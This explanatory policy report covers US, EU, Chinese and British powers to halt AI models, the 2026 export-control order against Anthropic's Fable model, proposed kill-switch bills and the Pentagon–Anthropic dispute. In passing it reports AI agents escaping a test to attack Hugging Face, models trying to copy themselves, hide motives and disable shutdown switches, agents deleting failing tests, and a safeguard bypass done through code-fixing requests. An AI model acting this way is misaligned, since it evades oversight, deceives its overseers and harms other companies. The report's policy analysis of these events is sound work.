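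Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that this concern has some factual basis, since the model can reportedly find and exploit unknown flaws. But the concern does not obviously justify a licence requirement broad enough to cover a British accountant.

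The other ground was a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. It is broader than the military-intelligence rule because it is not tied to particular countries. But it still authorises controls on exports, so Commerce also has to show that letting somebody use a model exports it.

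For people inside the United States, Commerce relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technical information to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The regulation applies to a "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic employee who works directly with Fable's weights probably receives such a release, but it is much less clear that a customer receives one by typing a question and reading the reply.

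### Is using a model an export?

Commerce could argue that the export is the weights, the model's answers or any use of the running model. The table adapts these three options from Rozenshtein's analysis.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence | Best argument for Commerce | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can see or copy them | The weights are the technology itself | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users are unaffected |
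| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | The answer reaches the user and may help to build something controlled | Lutnick's letter does not single out any answers or name the controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Filters may fail, and users can copy a model's abilities from its answers | BIS has long treated the remote use of software as a service, not an export |

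Only the last of these would support an order as broad as Lutnick's. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions against it, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

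Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. The department could argue that access can transfer some of a model's technology even if the weights stay in place, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of this practice, known as distillation.

But existing rules count against this argument. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable a release. The essay also argues that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available.

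Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal basis plausible. Writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, he suggested that a complete ban might be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users. On that view, the order's legality depends partly on the disputed facts about the bypass. The Harvard essay, which analyses the published text, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On these arguments, Commerce could probably have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights, but its case for restricting ordinary users looks weak.

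### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion also argued that Fable's answers were informational material, which Congress has shielded from some of the president's economic powers.

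Legion dropped the case once it had access again, so no judge ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that without clear rules every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). US courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it is likely to recur and too short to be fully litigated, but Legion withdrew before the court had to consider whether this dispute qualified.

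The Commerce Department kept the power it had used, which no court had approved or rejected, and it can use that power again. The episode lasted 18 days, less time than a federal lawsuit usually takes. A judge could block a future order faster with an emergency ruling, but only if someone asks for one. The developer is the obvious plaintiff, though it also needs the department's goodwill to get its model back, and in June Anthropic complied and negotiated.

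### Imposing the order and lifting it

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. An "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off, so Commerce could impose a worldwide restriction with less formal review than a single sale might need.

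Members of the committee also asked about Amazon's part. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic confirmed in its post that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers. A supplier can apparently trigger a halt by telling the government about a flaw, without cutting the computing power it provides. Reporting a flaw is also what a responsible partner should do, and the available accounts don't show that Amazon wanted the model taken offline.

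The order set no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted. In a press report that the software developer Willison quoted on his weblog, one source familiar with the administration's thinking said lifting the order might depend on an "attitude fix". In the end, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts more harmless coding work than before.

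This remedy did not match the reason given in Lutnick's letter. A classifier limits what any user can get from Fable, but it doesn't keep Russian or Chinese intelligence officers from opening accounts. Lutnick still announced that BIS had reassessed the "diversion risks" and withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government was probably concerned about the jailbreak, and the military-intelligence rule was the legal tool it had available.

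Anthropic's promises went well beyond the bypass. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well as these two (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). He reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

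- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

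None of this gives the government a formal veto over the next model, but Anthropic now has to weigh the chance that Commerce will call a disputed release a broken commitment and send another letter. It faces the same risk with the new classifier. Anthropic's engineers can still switch the classifier off without permission, but the company could lose its foreign customers overnight if they do.

The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after it withdrew the controls. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials about giving more Glasswing partners access. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that only approved US institutions had access in July and that nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

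The halt allowed time to build the classifier, but it probably could not have kept similar abilities from the public for long. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. If Anthropic was right, models already on the market could do everything Amazon had shown.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of first customers

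On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had already shown officials what the new models could do. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described the first users as a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI did not need an order to comply, as Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what could happen to a developer that refused a request.

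OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). It called the limited release a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

That process was supposed to come from an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. The order invites developers to show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The R Street Institute notes that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and argues that the Fable order in effect imposed the approval system the president had just disclaimed. Kessler linked the two orders when a congressman asked how the government could compel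 the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Officials had different roles in the two releases. For Mythos 5, Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter, and only they could have access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described only sharing its partners' names with the government, but Gold reports that the White House wanted to limit the model to partners the White House had approved. OpenAI still chooses its own first customers if the government can only read the list, but not if it can remove names.

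There are good reasons for officials to help choose who gets early access. They may know which power companies and banks are under attack and should get a strong defensive tool first, and which applicants have links to a hostile state. A developer choosing alone might favour its biggest customers. But early access is also a commercial advantage, and a company left off the list may never learn why. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Neither limited release had published criteria or a right of appeal.

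Anthropic had particular reason to worry about favouritism because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The GPT-5.6 request suggests that the government's concern extended beyond one company, although it made that request before OpenAI released the model and threatened Anthropic with prosecution three days after release.

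### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, with a deadline of 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who in the administration would decide when the public could use the models again.

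On the legal basis, the members asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consultation between departments and public notice. Kessler partly answered this in his July testimony by explaining why "is informed" letters need no review by other departments, but his explanation does not settle whether the separate power over emerging technologies requires such review.

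Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, asking for a reply within 30 days (Sen. Schiff's office (2026)). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, and they cited OpenAI's escaped agents as evidence that the government could not be passive, but they objected to secret and unpredictable decisions. Their questions included what legal authority lets officials demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how the government records such demands. Those questions apply to the June settlement, in which Anthropic changed a safeguard and accepted commitments on later models to end a restriction. The senators concluded that Congress and the administration should write a public framework into law.

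### The power after June

By early December 2026, no second export-control order against an AI model appeared to have become public. Because "is informed" letters are private, a smaller order could have gone unnoticed, but one that shut down another popular model would have been noticed.

The administration has kept up the threat of export controls. In an interview published on 19 October, Michael agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. By then he was a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relations with developers. He cited old limits on the export of encryption as a precedent. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, had used the same example in June to argue the opposite, because attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s generally failed. The comparison fits open-weight models much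 better than Fable, because anyone could copy encryption software once it was public, whereas Fable stayed on servers that Anthropic could switch off.

Commerce returned to remote access in November, with its licensing rule for chips bound for foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not hosted models. Commerce published the rule for the whole industry, unlike its letter to Anthropic. The rule also avoided the hardest legal question from June, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export.

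## Laws and bills that let a government order a shutdown

The Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic because Congress had never created a power to shut down AI. Elsewhere, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and Chinese regulators can suspend AI services offered to the public. In the United States, a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it.

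| | EU: Article 93 of the AI Act | China: rules on generative AI | US: AI Kill Switch Act | California: SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since August 2026 | In force since August 2023 | In a House committee | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Who could order a halt | The European Commission | The internet regulator and other authorities | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, if the attorney general sued |
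| On what finding | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | A serious breach, or one the provider won't correct | That a listed type of incident has occurred | A violation of the act |
| What they could order | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Suspension of the service | Anything from blocking one account to a full shutdown | An injunction, which might include a shutdown |
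| How fast | Normally after at least 10 working days; sooner if urgent | No fixed period | As soon as the Secretary makes the finding | As fast as the court acted |
| Who reviews it | EU courts | A higher authority or a court | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Higher courts |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, closure or loss of licences under other laws | Up to $20 million a day | Contempt of court |

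### The European Commission and Article 93

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Under *Article 93*, "Power to request measures", the European Commission may ask a provider to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request, up to a maximum of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

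A case can begin when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns that a model poses an identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents under Article 91. If those don't settle the matter, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, through the developer's interface or with deeper access, such as to the source code. The office may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. If the offer satisfies the Commission, the Commission can make it binding and close the case.

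The law makes few of these steps compulsory. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand measures to reduce a risk, but the text sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The dialogue is optional too. The Commission must normally give the developer a hearing, because the Act borrows its procedural rights from the EU's rules on unsafe products. Those rules give a company at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent to wait. In an emergency, the Commission could act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer could sue, but the measure would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. A withdrawal without any evaluation would be hard to defend in court as proportionate, so the Commission will probably evaluate first when it has time.

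The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. A month later, The Next Web reported that nobody outside the Commission knew whether it had used any of them, because the AI Office publishes nothing about its cases. A forced withdrawal of a popular model would have been hard to hide from users in 27 countries, so the Commission has probably not ordered one. It could have asked for documents or begun a dialogue without the public noticing.

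Article 93 has two large gaps. The first is that a power to withdraw products from the market is poorly suited to models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never on the market, and according to The Next Web, it is unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers that attack.

The Commission's order would also leave a geographic gap, because a developer could withdraw a model from the EU and keep serving it to everyone else from the same data centres. If the model helped hackers, an attacker outside the EU could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The order would work better indirectly, since few developers want to lose the European market and many would rather repair the model for all their customers, as Anthropic did with its new classifier in June.

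### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the same Act requires a different kind of off-switch for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to halt it in a safe state. This rule probably wouldn't cover the hypothetical bank's payment agent, but it would cover a system the bank used to judge people's creditworthiness.

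The overseer works for the organisation that uses the system and can press the stop button without an order from anyone. The button stops one system in one organisation, while the underlying model keeps running for every other customer. The safe-state requirement is useful because it forces the designer to decide in advance what happens to half-finished work. Providers do not have to comply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

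### China's power to suspend a service

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. These rules would therefore also not cover an attack by a model still in testing, like the one by OpenAI's model in July.

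In China, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If regulators find a breach, they apply the penalties in the country's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which include fines, closing a website and revoking a licence. Where those laws have no penalty for the breach, regulators can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

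Since January 2023, separate rules on "deep synthesis" (technology that generates or alters media) have let regulators require a suspension when they find a relatively large information-security risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Regulators can send the order to the company that supplies the underlying technology as well as to the company that runs the app. In the bank's case, an equivalent rule would let an official send the order directly to the model's developer.

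Local offices use these powers on small companies. In 2024, a district internet regulator in Chongqing ordered the operator of an AI writing website to suspend text generation for 15 days after the site had produced prohibited content. A service that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. China's system is the only one in the table that lets regulators both halt a service and routinely decide whether it may open.

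Governments can also abuse powers like these. The prohibited content includes incitement to subvert state power and material that undermines national unity, so officials can suspend a chatbot for political criticism under the same rules they would use if it gave instructions for building a weapon. A company can appeal to a higher authority or sue, but the suspension normally stays in force in the meantime, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

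Chinese officials can order network operators to block a foreign service that breaks the rules, which protects people in China from a model that Beijing cannot shut down. They cannot stop copies of Chinese open-weight models abroad, which would keep running even if officials suspended the developer's own chatbot.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives, the Californian Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texan Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Its rules would apply only to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price of American cloud services. The company would also have to offer the system to others, for instance through an interface or hosted service, and have earned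 at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test can delay coverage of new models. A company that released a powerful system in January might have earned nothing from it in the previous year, unless regulators treated it as a version of an older product. The bill also covers companies that run a product containing such a model, so a cloud company that resells a model could owe the same duties as the developer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It could use those updates to cover new models sooner, or to cover more companies than Congress intended.

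The bill would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department would have to consider requiring milder controls as well, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

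### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, following consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them could block the order. The incident would have to be one of four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
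- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the developer or operator loses control of the system, which pursues a goal they did not intend

Only the second kind requires any harm. The definition of losing control is also very broad. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the software could be pursuing an unintended goal, and many companies have seen agents do similar things. Because the order must be proportionate, such a case should not lead to a shutdown, but it would give the Secretary a lawful reason to start giving instructions.

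The trigger is narrow in one respect, because the Secretary can order a halt only after the incident has happened. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the tools that companies might have to keep. If testers discovered that a model could design a new virus but nobody had yet used it for that, the Secretary could not order a halt.

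Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June export order, but its text fits neither well. All four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had plainly left once they were inside another company's servers. It could also rely on the agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. A court might accept either argument, but a company could keep disputing them throughout the emergency.

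The bill covers the June case even less clearly. Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards by asking it to find and fix flaws in code. The model followed the request without concealing anything, and no one has shown that it harmed anybody. None of the bill's four kinds of incident clearly includes that, so an administration worried about a jailbreak would probably use export controls again, which the bill does not rule out.

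### Orders, appeals and fines

An emergency order could require anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. These are improvements on the June letter, which came with no public procedure. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report explaining the finding and the action ordered.

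The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The request would not pause the order, which makes sense in an emergency but means a mistaken shutdown could last a week before anyone had to review it. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test a company could pass to have one lifted. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June, when it had to negotiate its return.

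Fines would run to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's rent for the SpaceX data centres alone is about $41 million a day, so a large developer could afford to defy an order for some time if it expected to win in court. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which executives are much less likely to defy.

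The bill is more lenient when the shutdown mechanism itself fails. A company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. If a developer learned during an emergency that its shutdown command had missed a data centre, it could have 30 days to repair the fault without penalty, though it would still have to carry out the Secretary's order some other way. Regular shutdown drills would find such faults earlier, and the department could try to require drills in its rules.

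### Objections to the bill

Lieu's colleagues and the press have raised several objections. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, which raises the same worry about favouritism as the June order. The required finding, the report to Congress and the appeals court all make abuse harder, but the court might take weeks, and a hostile official could cite the broad definition of losing control to justify a shutdown. Lieu's office answers that the government needs "clear authority and process" because officials otherwise improvise, as they did with the export law. This is a good argument for having a procedure, but it would be stronger if the bill stopped officials from bypassing it.

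A shutdown power could also give attackers a target, because anyone who stole the right credentials could cut off every customer's access to a model at once. The bill reduces this danger by giving the Secretary authority over the company but no remote control over its servers. A hacker inside the department could not switch anything off directly, but might still send a forged order. The company could have little time to verify it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a genuine order it received on a Friday evening. Developers already have controls that can withdraw a model, as Anthropic showed that night, so requiring them seems to add little risk if several people must approve their use.

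A sudden halt would harm customers whether or not the order was justified. The bill instructs the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The bill's option of moving users to an earlier model would also help many customers. In June, those who lost Fable could still use Opus 4.8. This option works only if the fault is confined to the newest model and the older one can do the job. The section on emergency orders does not repeat the instruction to consider infrastructure, although an order that cut off hospitals without warning might fail the proportionality test.

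Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill as written does not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report from August. He called them "a difficult problem" and left open whether an alert system might later include them. A shutdown order would also fail to reach closed models on foreign servers, and some customers could switch to those within hours.

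The bill would be most useful for stopping particular agents that are causing damage. If 700 agents running on one company's servers are attacking a power company, a shutdown order could stop them even if a rival's model is available in Shanghai. A domestic halt achieves much less against a capability that has already spread.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the bill could be hard to put into practice because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. The bill treats such behaviour as grounds for an order, but an order is of little use once a model has escaped to computers the company doesn't control. A rule requiring companies to contain a model before testing it would help more in that case.

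Lieu answered the complaint that the bill would slow innovation by comparing it to car crash tests. He said the government would not interfere with how companies build a model, but somebody must be able to shut it down if it turns out to have a catastrophic flaw. The comparison makes the bill look a little better than it is, because regulators run crash tests before many people have bought the car, while the Secretary could act only after an accident.

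### Kennedy's bill and the other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. This avoids giving officials the power to order a shutdown. It also would not solve the problem OpenAI had in July, when the company could have stopped its agents at any time but its staff took hours or weeks to realise that they should.

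On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul's question is fair because the Senate bill covers "advanced" AI in general. The House bill's thresholds largely address it, though a prescription checker built on a covered model would still stop working if that model went offline.

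Kennedy had little support in his own party. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told reporters, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His bill does not appear to have come to a vote by early December. The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

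Their prospects may then improve. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party group of House members on AI safety. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

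A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill one of the gaps in Lieu's bill. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before anyone was hurt, and could intervene while a model was still in development, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But they would have to judge a danger that had not yet materialised, and the developer would probably dispute the test results. A company that disobeyed could face criminal and civil penalties. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was rewriting it in November, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

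### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California came close to requiring an off-switch two years before these bills. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and all altered versions under its control. It would also have had to state in writing when it would do so. Cloud companies would have needed the means to shut down the computing power that customers used to train or run such models. SB 1047 would have covered models in training, which Lieu's bill largely leaves out.

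Critics worried about open-weight models here too. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to delete it. Wiener had already limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. That reassured people who wanted to build on published weights, but it also let developers escape much of the duty by publishing their models' weights.

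Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for risky decisions, and warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection holds for many ordinary harms, but the models that broke out of their tests in 2026 were among the most expensive ever made. A shutdown duty for such models would not have prevented rules for smaller ones.

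Newsom issued his own order on 18 September 2026. Outside a declared emergency, a California governor can use such orders to direct state agencies and set conditions for what they buy, but not to create a new power to fine or shut down a private company. The legislature would therefore have to pass any replacement for SB 1047's shutdown duty.

### Britain's refusal

The British government has refused to create a dedicated power to shut down AI models. It generally holds that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use, because a medical or financial regulator understands the risks in its own field. Ministers have also worried that broad early rules would hold back innovation and investment. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill.

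Regulating at the point of use makes sense for the bank's payment agent, because a financial regulator could tell the bank to stop using it and would know how that affected the payment system. This approach works badly for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, because no single regulator supervises where it is used. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or to halt one.

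In an extreme case, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting energy supplies or communications, and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations could prohibit an activity or allow the government to take over property, which might include a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Anyone who disobeys them faces at most three months in prison. The regulations could stop a model in a British data centre, but most frontier models used in Britain come from American companies, which could keep running them on servers abroad.

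## The Pentagon's demand that suppliers drop their usage restrictions

Governments are also large customers for AI, and they can press suppliers to remove safeguards as well as to add them. In the winter of 2025–26 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two courts have since reviewed that label under different laws and disagreed.

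Much of the evidence is public because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, draws on the two sides' emails, draft contracts and sworn statements.

### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency granted the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

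Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding to fire.

Both limits were contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy there. If an officer broke the rules, the model might have refused, but nobody at Anthropic would have known. The Pentagon therefore already had much of the practical ability to ignore the limits, but it did not have the right to do so and set out to obtain it.

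### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows, even if Anthropic's policy prohibited it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from December until early March.

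On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his staff to put the clause into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier a reason to ask for one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

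The two threats are hard to believe together, because a company too dangerous to buy from cannot also be one the military must have. The second threat was also legally uncertain. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but no court has decided whether the government could use it to force a developer to drop a usage policy or retrain a model, and Hegseth did not try to.

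Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post and declared that no company that does business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

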